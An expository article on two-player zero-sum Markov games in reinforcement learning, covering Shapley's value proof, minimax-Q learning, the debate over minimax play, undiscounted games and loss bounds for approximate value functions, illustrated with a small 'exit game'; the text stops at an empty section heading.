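# Zero-sum Markov games in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and value-function approximation in them

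## Markov decision processes, matrix games and Markov games

A two-player zero-sum Markov game models a contest played over many rounds. In each round, both players observe the current situation, called the state, and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint choice determines a reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Zero-sum" means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

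Some forty years later, the model entered reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the rewards its actions bring. Most work in the field assumed a single decision-maker, and in 1994 Littman objected in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this treats other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour. In large games, keeping a separate estimate for every state and every pair of actions takes too much memory, so a learner instead computes its estimates from a formula with comparatively few adjustable weights. This is called value-function approximation, and it raises the question of how much a player loses when the formula is slightly wrong.

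### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one decision-maker, the agent, in an environment that has no goals of its own. It has finite sets of states S and actions A, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, its expected reward is R(s, a), and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the expected reward and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

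A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) that the agent takes action a in state s. A pure policy puts all the probability in each state on one action, while a mixed policy spreads it over several. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps ahead. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts as about 0.73. Littman also interprets γ as the probability that play continues after the current move, which gives the same expected total.

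Two functions record how much the agent can expect. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy from then on. For an optimal policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, takes as the starting point for computing values:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

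V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is that of the best action available in it. An agent that knows Q can therefore act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the largest Q-value. Every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is pure, meaning that it never randomises, and stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Randomising cannot help, because the value of a mixed policy in a state is a weighted average of the Q-values there, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

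### Matrix games

That argument breaks down as soon as a second player chooses at the same time. The simplest case is the matrix game, which has no states and lasts one round. A table gives the agent's payoff for each of its own actions (the rows) against each action of the opponent (the columns), and the opponent receives the negative of the same number. In rock-paper-scissors the table is:

| Agent | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
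|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, every pure policy loses to some reply, so an agent that always plays rock will lose every round once the opponent notices. No mixed policy does best against every opponent either. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The player who wins on a match should show heads against an opponent who always shows heads, but tails against one who always shows tails, so no single policy is best against both.

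Game theory resolves the difficulty by judging each policy against its worst-case opponent. The best policy is the one with the highest worst-case result, and that result is the minimax value of the game. As Littman points out, this criterion favors a cautious policy that can force a draw against anyone over a daring one that wins heavily against some opponents and loses heavily to others.

For rock-paper-scissors, suppose that the agent wants to guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least V. Its three probabilities must then satisfy one inequality for each action of the opponent:

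- against rock: π(paper) − π(scissors) ≥ V
- against paper: π(scissors) − π(rock) ≥ V
- against scissors: π(rock) − π(paper) ≥ V

The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. Finding the largest V for which some policy meets all these conditions is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard methods solve quickly. This one is easy to solve by hand. If we add the three inequalities, the left-hand sides cancel and leave 0 ≥ 3V, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. To guarantee 0, each of the three differences must be at least 0, and since they sum to 0, they must all equal 0. The three probabilities are therefore equal, so each is one third.

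The same method works for any payoff table M. The agent maximises V subject to Σ_a π(a) M(a, o) ≥ V for every opponent action o. The constraints only need to cover the opponent's pure actions, because a mixed reply gives the agent a weighted average of its payoffs against those actions, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

### Markov games

A Markov game has a matrix game in every state, and the players' actions together determine which one comes next. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) defines the two-player zero-sum version as a tuple (S, A, O, P, R, γ), and recent work such as *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) still uses this definition. S, A and γ are the same as in an MDP, and O is the set of the opponent's actions. R(s, a, o) is the agent's expected reward when the agent plays a and the opponent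 plays o in state s, and the opponent's reward is −R(s, a, o). P(s, a, o, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ after those actions. σ is the opponent's policy.

The Bellman equation carries over with one change in each line:

Q(s, a, o) = R(s, a, o) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, o, s′) V(s′)

V(s) = max_π(s) min_o Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a, o)

V(s) is the minimax value of state s, the largest expected return the agent can guarantee from there against every opponent. Shapley proved that this value exists. The second line is the matrix game's linear program with Q(s, a, o) as the payoff table.

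MDPs and matrix games are both special cases of Markov games, as Littman notes. If the opponent has only one action, o drops out of every formula, leaving an ordinary MDP. If there is only one state, the future is worth the same γV whatever the players do. Adding this constant to every entry of the payoff table does not change the best policy, so the agent plays the matrix game R in every round, and the value of the whole game is the value of one round divided by 1 − γ.

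Some authors fix the number of rounds instead of discounting. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, points out that stationary policies are then typically not optimal, because good play depends on how much time is left. In the discounted game, stationary policies are enough.

The exit game is a small example of these definitions. In each round, two players each choose Stay or Leave, until at least one of them leaves. The discount factor is 0.9.

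| Agent | Opponent stays | Opponent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | no reward, play continues | agent gets 1, play ends |
| Leaves | agent gets 1, play ends | agent gets 0, play ends |

The agent wants exactly one player to leave, and the opponent wants to prevent that. The game has one state where the players act and one where play is over. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) classifies this type of game as an absorbing game. If V is the value of the state where the players act, the Q-values there are 0.9V when both stay, 1 when exactly one leaves and 0 when both leave. The exit game is also a very small instance of Lagoudakis and Parr's opt-out game, which models two business partners who can each keep a venture going or force a division of its assets.

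The exit game differs from an MDP in four ways, and all four hold for Markov games in general.

The value of a policy now depends on the opponent's policy. An agent that always stays earns 1 against an opponent that leaves at once and nothing against one that also stays forever. A best response is a policy that does best against one fixed policy of the other player. Finding one is an ordinary MDP, since the opponent's randomness can be treated as part of the environment. Farina writes the merged rewards as R_σ(s, a) = Σ_o σ(s, o) R(s, a, o), and the transition probabilities average in the same way. It follows that some best response is always pure. The reduction requires the opponent's policy to be fixed. If the opponent is also learning, the agent faces an MDP that keeps changing, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the cases where the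 correspondence between games and MDPs fails.

The best policy may have to be mixed. In the exit game, an agent that always stays can end up with 0, and so can one that always leaves, because the opponent can leave in the same round. Tossing a fair coin in every round does better. If the opponent leaves, the agent has an even chance of having stayed, so it earns 0.5 on average. If the opponent stays, the agent has an even chance of leaving and collecting 1, and otherwise the game continues. This policy guarantees an average of at least 0.5, so the minimax value is at least 0.5. The exploitability of a policy is the amount by which its return against a best response falls short of the minimax value, so always staying has an exploitability of at least 0.5. Littman gives a similar example from a simplified grid soccer game, where a defender can block any predictable attacker indefinitely, so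 the attacker must choose at random between standing still and moving.

To find the value of a state in an MDP, an agent takes the largest of a short list of action values. In a Markov game, it must solve a linear program each time. The programs are small but numerous. Lagoudakis and Parr observe that Littman's learner solved one at each of its million training steps.

In a two-player Markov game, the Q-function depends on both players' actions. A table of Q-values therefore needs an entry for every pair of actions in each state, and the agent must observe its opponent's action to know which entry to update.

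Two players who both follow minimax policies are in a Nash equilibrium because each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. A zero-sum game has a unique value, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) correctly states, but it can have more than one equilibrium. If all payoffs are 0, for example, every pair of policies is an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso's statement that zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium is therefore too strong.

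### Turn-based games

The players must randomise because neither knows the other's current move. In chess and backgammon, by contrast, only one player moves at a time. *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) describes such a turn-based game as an MDP whose states are divided between two players, one maximising and the other minimising the same quantity. An MDP is then the special case in which the maximising player controls every state.

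Pure policies suffice here, for the same reason as in an MDP. Whoever owns a state chooses from a list of known values, and mixing them cannot beat the best item on the list. When the agent moves first and the opponent replies within the same round, the value of a state is

V(s) = max_a min_o Q(s, a, o)

and no linear program is necessary. The opponent's policy must then depend on the agent's action as well as on the state, which is how *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) defines it.

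The value of the exit game depends on the order of moves. If the agent moves first and the opponent sees the move, the opponent copies it, so the agent never gets anything and the value is 0. If the opponent moves first and the agent sees the move, the agent does the opposite and collects 1 immediately. If they move simultaneously, the value lies between 0 and 1, and the agent must keep its choice unpredictable to reach it.

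### What the model assumes

Both players in a Markov game see the current state. Poker does not fit this model because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Researchers usually study it as an imperfect-information extensive-form game instead. Ding notes that play must form a tree in that model, whereas in a Markov game many histories can lead to the same state.

A zero-sum Markov game has two players with exactly opposed interests. With more players, or with rewards that do not sum to zero, equilibria in stationary policies still exist, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* calls them Markov perfect equilibria. But such a game can have several equilibria with different values, so the value of a state depends on which equilibrium the players reach. The zero-sum assumption removes this ambiguity but excludes cooperation.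 It can still be useful when the players are not really adversaries. Lagoudakis and Parr model a network router and the server it feeds as opponents, although they may not be, to find a policy for the router that copes with the worst service conditions.

Littman remarks that some games have no optimal policy without discounting, because it pays to postpone a risky action indefinitely. In the exit game with γ = 1, for example, no policy guarantees a payoff of 1. An agent that leaves with probability 0.01 in each round guarantees itself 0.99, and one that leaves with probability 0.001 guarantees itself 0.999. But an agent that never leaves guarantees itself nothing, because the opponent can stay forever.

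### Why large games need approximate values

The exit game has four Q-values. Lagoudakis and Parr's version of the soccer game, on which they later tested their learning method, has far more. Two players occupy different squares of a grid, one of them has the ball, and each can move in four directions or stand still. A 4×4 grid allows 16 × 15 placements of the players and 2 possible owners of the ball, for a total of 480 states. Each state has 5 × 5 pairs of actions, so a complete table holds 12,000 Q-values. On a 40×40 grid, the table holds 127,920,000.

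Value-function approximation replaces the table with a formula. Lagoudakis and Parr use a linear one, Q̂(s, a, o) = φ₁(s, a, o)w₁ + … + φₖ(s, a, o)wₖ. The designer chooses the features φ, such as the attacker's distance from the goal, and the learner adjusts only the weights w. For the 4×4 grid, Lagoudakis and Parr use 36 features for each of the 25 action pairs, or 900 weights. For larger grids they use 1,400 weights, regardless of size. A neural network is a more flexible formula, usually with many more weights.

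A table can represent any set of 12,000 Q-values, but 900 weights can represent only a small fraction of those sets, which will generally not include the true Q-values. The agent therefore solves its linear program in each state with slightly wrong payoffs. The resulting policy would be optimal if those payoffs were correct, but the opponent plays the real game and can look for states where they are wrong.

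## Proof that the minimax value exists and can be computed

In most Markov games no policy is best against every opponent, so the minimax value is defined by how each policy does against its worst-case opponent. The Bellman equation for Markov games expresses the value of each state through the values of later states, and play may return from those to the first one. A circular equation like this can have no solution or several. Even a unique solution might differ from what the agent can guarantee, since an opponent can remember the whole history of play and plan many rounds ahead. Lloyd Shapley resolved both problems in a 1953 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

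### Shapley's argument

In Shapley's game, play has some chance of stopping in every round, and there is no discount factor. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, writes s for the smallest stopping probability over all states and action pairs. If no single payoff exceeds M in size, a player can expect to win or lose at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s. Since 1 − s plays the same role as γ, the argument also holds for discounted games and is given below in terms of γ.

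The proof starts from a theorem about matrix games, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928, according to *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*. The theorem states that the largest average payoff the agent can guarantee by randomising equals the smallest average payoff the opponent can hold it to by randomising. This common number is the value of the matrix game, val(M). The order of moves mattered in the exit game because a player who moves second sees the other's action. The theorem implies that a player loses nothing by announcing its probabilities, as long as the action it then draws stays hidden.

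Now take any guess V at the values of the states. In each state, the guess produces a matrix game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the discounted guesses for the next state. The minimax operator T replaces the guess for each state by the value of its matrix game:

(TV)(s) = val[ R(s, a, o) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, o, s′) V(s′) ]

A guess solves the Bellman equation exactly when T leaves it unchanged, which makes it a fixed point of T.

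In a matrix game, changing each payoff by at most d changes the value of the game by at most d. Suppose every entry of table C is within d of the same entry of table B. If the agent plays its minimax policy for B in C, it earns at least val(B) − d against any reply, so val(C) is at least val(B) − d. Swapping the two tables shows that val(B) is at least val(C) − d.

Suppose next that two guesses V and U differ by at most D in any state. The payoff tables that they produce contain the same rewards and differ only in the discounted next-state values. Each entry there is γ times a weighted average of guesses, so the entries differ by at most γD. By the previous step, the values of the matrix games also differ by at most γD:

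max_s |(TV)(s) − (TU)(s)| ≤ γ max_s |V(s) − U(s)|

An operator with this property is a contraction. With γ = 0.9, each application of T brings any two guesses at least 10% closer together. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* derives the same inequality from two simpler facts: raising the next-state values never lowers the result, and adding a constant t to all of them raises the result by at most γt.

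A contraction has at most one fixed point, because the distance between any two would be at most γ times itself, so it must be 0. Value iteration starts from any guess V₀ and applies T repeatedly. Each change is at most γ times the size of the one before, so the changes have a finite sum and the guesses converge to a limit V* with TV* = V*. After t steps, the error is at most γᵗ times the error of V₀.

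It remains to show that V* is what the players can guarantee. Let the agent play, in every state, a minimax policy of the matrix game built from V*. Then in every round t, whatever the opponent does and however much it remembers,

E[rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁)] ≥ V*(sₜ)

Multiply the inequality for round t by γᵗ and add up the first n rounds. The V* terms of neighbouring rounds cancel, which leaves

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] ≥ V*(s₀) − γⁿ E[V*(sₙ)]

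The last term vanishes as n grows, because V* is bounded and γ is less than 1. The agent therefore secures at least V*(s₀). The same calculation for the opponent shows that it can hold the agent to at most V*(s₀). So V* is the minimax value, and each player can guarantee it with a stationary policy, usually a mixed one, even against an opponent that remembers the full history of play.

Sorin's version of this step covers approximately optimal policies. If a player's policy is within ε of optimal in each state's matrix game, its total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ = 0.9. The bound therefore applies when the linear programs are solved only to within ε, provided that their payoffs come from the true V*.

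The two minimax policies also form a Nash equilibrium. The agent's policy guarantees it a return of at least V*, and the opponent's policy limits that return to at most V*, so the return is exactly V* when both players use them. Neither player gains by switching alone, because each bound holds whatever the other player does. The same argument applies to any choice of minimax policies. If there are several, each of the agent's is in equilibrium with each of the opponent's.

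When rewards do not sum to zero, the operator on values is no longer monotone. Sorin therefore proves that stationary equilibria exist by applying Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the players' policies instead of using a contraction. The theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no procedure that converges to one.

### The exit game solved

Let V be a guess at the value of the exit game. If the agent stays with probability p, it earns 0.9Vp + (1 − p) against an opponent that stays and p against one that leaves. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/(2 − 0.9V). The value of the matrix game is then also p, so

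TV = 1/(2 − 0.9V)

Setting TV = V gives 0.9V² − 2V + 1 = 0. One root exceeds 1, the most the agent can collect, so V* is the other root, (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ = 0.760. The agent also stays with probability 0.760. The game's symmetry makes the opponent's minimax policy the same.

Value iteration from 0 approaches this number as follows:

| Steps | V | Error | Largest error the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
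| 0 | 0.000 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.115 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.055 | 0.554 |
| 4 | 0.732 | 0.028 | 0.498 |

Each entry in the second column is also the value of the game if it stops after that many rounds. The error shrinks much faster than the proof guarantees. Near the fixed point, each step multiplies it by about 0.52, which is γ times the probability that both players stay and the game continues. The proof's factor is 0.9 because it must also cover games that never end early. With that factor, reducing the error to 0.01 could take 42 steps, but here it takes six.

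The value (1 − √0.1)/0.9 is irrational, although every reward and probability in the game is rational. That cannot happen in an MDP, where the value of an optimal policy solves a system of linear equations. Computing the value of a Markov game therefore generally means computing it to any desired accuracy. Value iteration does this by solving one linear program per state at each step. Policy iteration, which a later section covers, is meant to take fewer steps.

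Now that we know the value, we can compute the exploitability of the earlier examples exactly. It is 0.760 for always staying and 0.260 for tossing a fair coin, which guarantees 0.5.

An ordinary single-agent learner also learns to always stay if it trains against a uniformly random opponent. This opponent leaves half the time, so staying forever is worth W = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9W, which gives W = 0.909, while leaving earns only 0.5. The learner has correctly solved the MDP that this opponent creates, but its policy is worth 0 against a best response.

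### Minimax-Q

Value iteration needs the reward and transition functions. A learner that does not know them has to estimate values from the rounds it plays. For MDPs, Q-learning does this by nudging Q(s, a) after each move towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. Littman adapted the method to zero-sum Markov games under the name minimax-Q. After a round in which the players chose a and o, the agent received r and play moved to s′, the learner makes the update

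Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γV(s′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation can move the estimate. The learner then solves the linear program for state s again, which gives a new V(s) and a new policy for s. With some fixed probability, the learner picks a random action instead of following this policy, so that it keeps trying every action.

Suppose that a learner in the exit game knows the three payoffs that end play, and that its estimate for both players staying is 0. Its V is then 0.5. If both players stay in the next round, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.045 and V rises to 0.512. Value iteration would have raised V to 0.645 in one step. Minimax-Q takes smaller steps because, in most games, an observed transition is only one sample from many possible ones.

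Littman's 1994 paper did not prove that these estimates converge. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalls being unable to find a proof until Csaba Szepesvári helped to work out the right conditions. The retrospective also says that Littman later discovered that Shapley's convergence result for value iteration predates MDPs, which date from 1957. Littman had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, but came to see MDPs as a restriction of Markov games.

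*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) gives the proof for a family of models called generalised MDPs. Their Bellman equation has two operators, one that summarises the values of the actions and one that summarises the values of the possible next states. If the first operator is a maximum, the model is an MDP, and if it is the value of a matrix game, the model is a Markov game. The proof requires each operator to be a non-expansion, meaning that its result never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Shapley's step about payoff tables establishes this for matrix games. The minimum, mean and median are also non-expansions, but the mode and the Boltzmann-weighted average, a common way of softening the maximum, are not.

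Learning adds two difficulties to value iteration. Each target is noisy because the next state is random, and each target relies on V(s′), which is still wrong. Littman and Szepesvári's theorem handles these with separate conditions. The first is that the averaging would converge to the correct values if the targets used the true values, which follows from a classical result on averaging noisy observations. The second is that errors in the current values enter each update with at most γ times the weight on new information. In minimax-Q, new information has weight α and an error in V(s′) has weight γα, so this condition holds. Errors therefore shrink overall, even though the learner updates one entry at a time and relies on outdated values for the others.

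The result is that the table converges to the true Q-values with probability 1, under three assumptions besides γ < 1 and finite sets of states and actions:

- The learner updates every entry (s, a, o) infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both.
- The rewards have finite variance.

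*A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) is the journal version of the analysis. The guarantee concerns the limit and doesn't bound how long the estimates take to become good. It applies to a table with one entry per state and action pair.

The second assumption is easy to break in practice. In his 1994 soccer experiment, Littman multiplied the learning rate by 0.9999954 at every step, so the sum of the rates could never exceed about 217,000. With such a schedule, the estimates can stop changing before they reach the correct values.

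The first assumption depends partly on the opponent. Suppose a minimax-Q learner plays the exit game against an opponent that always leaves, with all its estimates starting at 1, as in Littman's algorithm. It learns that staying earns 1 and that leaving at the same time as the opponent earns 0. It never sees what happens when the opponent stays, so those two estimates remain at 1. Always staying then appears to guarantee 1, so the learner settles on that policy, which is fully exploitable, even though it uses the minimax update throughout. Littman acknowledges in his retrospective that an uncooperative opponent may show the learner only a small part of the game, and that the learner may then play very badly elsewhere.

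A later algorithm, R-Max, deals with this differently. According to the retrospective, it builds an approximate model of the game from experience and assumes that any state it has not visited often enough gives the maximum possible reward, which leads it to explore unfamiliar states. R-Max plays close to optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps, which is a much stronger guarantee than convergence in the limit.

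Minimax-Q also has to observe the opponent's actions. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) drops this requirement. Its learners see only their own rewards and may not know that an opponent exists. Each learner estimates how well its own actions are doing, which indirectly reflects the opponent's play, and updates different estimates at two different speeds. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) reviews such independent learning rules and presents one that is guaranteed to converge in the zero-sum case.

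### The dispute over minimax as a goal

The minimax policy in the exit game earns 0.760 against every opponent, because it makes staying and leaving equally good replies. Against an opponent that tosses a coin, always staying earns 0.909. A minimax player would earn 0.149 less than that in every game against the same opponent.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, support this objection with the example of rock-paper-scissors tournaments. The only equilibrium is to play each action with probability one third, but a player who did so would not win the tournament. The winner of the 2005 championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, described reading opponents' minds. The same argument applies to games with many states, where the number of possible strategies is immense and no opponent is likely to have worked out an equilibrium.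 However, Shoham et al. expect that two computer programs that played rock-paper-scissors for long enough would tend towards the equilibrium, and they acknowledge that approximate equilibria have been a useful guide in building poker programs.

The complaint can be stated formally with two criteria that Fudenberg and Levine proposed in 1995. A learning rule is safe if it guarantees at least the minimax value. It is consistent if, against an opponent that draws its actions from a fixed distribution, it does at least as well as the best response to the actions that opponent has played. The minimax policy in the exit game is safe but not consistent.

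Meeting both criteria is possible, at least in simple settings. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham require a learner to play nearly a best response to a chosen class of opponents and to earn at least the minimax value against everyone else. Their algorithm starts with a trial period. If the opponent's behaviour looks stationary, the algorithm plays a best response to it, and whenever its average payoff drops below the guaranteed level, it returns to the minimax policy. In a tournament over a large suite of matrix games, with 200,000 rounds per match, it earned the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. But these were repeated matrix games with known payoffs. Shoham and colleagues noted in 2006 that work on a related criterion, learning without regret, had stayed within repeated games because it was hard to extend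 to games with many states.

Littman had anticipated the objection in 1994. An opponent can exploit an agent that keeps adapting by first teaching it a bad policy. In the exit game, the opponent could leave often enough for the agent to settle on always staying, and then switch to staying. The agent would earn nothing until it noticed the change. Whether the opponent gains overall depends on how much reward it gives up while teaching the agent and how quickly the agent recovers.

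The 2019 retrospective discusses a related criticism, that an agent that never stops learning may not need a mixed policy, since it can correct any habit that an opponent begins to exploit. Littman concedes that the sharp line between training and testing in the 1994 experiments was artificial, but still considers it reasonable to want training to produce a good policy that works without further learning, as researchers expect in the rest of machine learning.

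That reply is convincing for a policy that its designer will freeze and then use against unknown opponents. Such a policy cannot respond when someone finds its weakness, and in the exit game it risks losing 0.760 against a good opponent for an extra 0.149 against a random one. The objection is stronger when an agent meets the same weak opponent many times and can keep learning. But in games where opponents make outright mistakes, a minimax policy gives up less than the objection implies, because it can gain from those mistakes. Littman's minimax-Q players won 99.3% of their soccer games against a random opponent.

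In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) aim most of their criticism at methods that extend Q-learning to games with several possible equilibria, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a player nothing unless the others play their parts. A minimax policy's guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, and their survey accepts minimax-Q as a sensible way to design an agent for zero-sum games.

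### Games without discounting

Shapley's proof uses γ < 1 twice. In the exit game with γ = 1, the operator becomes TV = 1/(2 − V), and value iteration from 0 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The iterates still converge to the correct value, 1, which the agent can approach but not guarantee. The error after t steps is 1/(t + 1), so each step removes a smaller fraction of the remaining error.

A worse problem is that an agent that knows the exact value of every state can still derive a worthless policy from it. With V = 1, staying earns 1 in the matrix game whatever the opponent does, so its minimax policy is to always stay. In the real game, this policy earns 0 against an opponent that also stays. The proof fails because, without discounting, the leftover term γⁿV*(sₙ) need not vanish. The opponent can keep the agent forever in a state that is worth 1 and never let it collect that reward.

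Games that never end are usually scored by the average reward per round. *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proves that every such game with finitely many states and actions has a value, which equals the limit of the discounted values as γ approaches 1. For any ε > 0, each player has a strategy that comes within ε of the value, both in the infinite game and in every sufficiently long finite game. Earlier proofs covered only special cases, including games in which one player moves at a time and absorbing games like the exit game.

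The limit of the discounted value as γ → 1 was already known to exist, because Bewley and Kohlberg had shown in 1976 that this value can be written as a series in fractional powers of 1 − γ. In the exit game, the power is one half. If the agent collects 1 in every round from the one in which it wins, and its payoff is the discounted average of these rewards, the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). This is again 0.760 at γ = 0.9, and it rises to 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and 0.990 at γ = 0.9999.

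The strategies in Mertens and Neyman's proof are not stationary. A player divides the game into blocks and chooses a discount rate for each block from a running score of its payoffs. Within the block, it follows the optimal stationary policy of the game with that discount rate. The idea goes back to a strategy that Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 for one example, the Big Match.

Stationary policies are still sufficient in some undiscounted games. *An accretive operator approach to ergodic zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) considers the equation λ + u(s) = val[R(s, a, o) + Σ_s′ P(s, a, o, s′) u(s′)], in which λ is the same for every state and u(s) measures the advantage of starting in s. If the equation has a solution, the value is λ from every starting state and u yields optimal strategies for both players. Conditions that guarantee a solution require, roughly, that play keep returning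 to the same states. The exit game violates them because play never returns after an exit.

Computing the undiscounted value as a limit is awkward because it requires solving a series of discounted games with γ ever closer to 1. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) give a formula for the undiscounted value in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. All of these results rely on a finite set of states. With infinitely many states, the long-run average and the limit of the discounted values can both exist and still differ, even in an MDP.

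## Proven bounds on the loss from an approximate value function

A learner with an approximate value function V acts greedily by playing, in each state, the minimax policy of the matrix game built from V. If V differs from V*, this policy may guarantee less than V*. Lagoudakis and Parr derived a bound on this loss using only the contraction property, so it holds for every finite discounted Markov game and any form of value-function approximation.

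### From the residual to the loss

The natural measure of an estimate's quality is its distance from V*, but a learner that needs an estimate does not know V*. It can, however, apply the minimax operator T to V and see how much the values change. The largest change in any state is the residual:

δ = ‖TV − V‖

Here ‖V − U‖ stands for the largest difference between V and U in any state. V* has a residual of 0, because T leaves it unchanged. For any other estimate, we can go from V* to V by way of TV:

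‖V* − V‖ ≤ ‖TV* − TV‖ + ‖TV − V‖ ≤ γ‖V* − V‖ + δ

Moving the γ term to the left gives ‖V* − V‖ ≤ δ/(1 − γ), so an estimate with a small residual is close to the true values.

The learner also needs to know how good its policy π is. Let T_π be the operator that holds the agent's policy fixed and lets only the opponent choose:

(T_πV)(s) = min_o Σ_a π(s, a) [R(s, a, o) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, o, s′) V(s′)]

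The fixed point V_π of T_π is the return that π guarantees against a best response. T_π is a contraction with factor γ for the same reason as T, since it solves matrix games in which the agent has only one mixed policy. The distance between V_π and V is therefore at most ‖T_πV − V‖/(1 − γ).

Now the greedy step matters. It picks π so that π attains the value of every matrix game built from V, which means that T_πV = TV. The two operators therefore have the same residual at V. Both V* and V_π lie within δ/(1 − γ) of V, so they lie within twice that distance of each other:

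‖V* − V_π‖ ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

Measuring distances from TV instead of V improves the bound slightly. Applying T to V* and V multiplies the distance between them by at most γ, and applying T_π to V_π and V does the same. Both operators turn V into TV, so V* and V_π each lie within γδ/(1 − γ) of TV, and the bound becomes 2γδ/(1 − γ).

Lagoudakis and Parr state these results for Q-functions, and the proof is the same. If δ is now the residual of the estimated Q-function, the true Q-function lies within δ/(1 − γ) of the estimate, and the greedy policy's Q-values lie within 2γδ/(1 − γ) of the true ones.

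The MDP version of the bound goes back to 1993 and to Williams and Baird, who published *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* in 1994. Their result carries over unchanged to Markov games because the argument uses only the facts that both operators are contractions with factor γ and that they agree at V. T_π is a linear formula in an MDP and contains a minimum over the opponent's actions in a game, but no step depends on that difference. Lagoudakis and Parr credit Littman with pointing out that the bounds should therefore hold for all generalised MDPs.

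A small example shows that the tightened bound cannot be improved in MDPs. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent chooses once between state A, which gives a reward of 0.2 in every round forever, and state B, which never gives any reward. A is worth 2 and B is worth 0. Suppose also that the estimate is 1 for both, and 0.9 for the state where the agent chooses. Applying the operator changes the estimate for A to 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and the estimate for B to 0.9, so the residual is 0.1. Since A and B have the same estimate, the agent may pick B. It then receives 0 instead of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and this loss equals the bound, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.8.

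Since every MDP is also a Markov game, no smaller bound that depends only on γ and δ can hold for all Markov games.

A related bound starts from the distance D between V and V*. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that in an MDP the greedy policy loses at most 2γD/(1 − γ). They interpret this as a loss of about twice the approximation error in every round. If the agent's reward function is also wrong, by up to α, the bound grows by 2α/(1 − γ). The contraction argument extends the main bound to games:

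‖V* − V_π‖ ≤ ‖TV* − TV‖ + ‖T_πV − T_πV_π‖ ≤ γD + γ(D + ‖V* − V_π‖)

Singh and Yee repeat Williams and Baird's observation that nobody can compute D in practice, because it requires V*. The residual does not require V*, but Lagoudakis and Parr consider it equally impractical to compute in large games, because it is a maximum over all states. In their 40×40 soccer game, finding it would mean solving a linear program for each of 5,116,800 states. They call the significance of the bounds "more motivational than practical". The bounds give a reason to expect good play from a formula that can represent the values accurately, but they do not show that any particular formula will play well.

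Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a tiny loss can still fail completely at its task. If the only goal is to reach a state 50 steps away, and γ = 0.9, then reaching it is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a policy that never gets there loses only that much.

### The bound in the exit game

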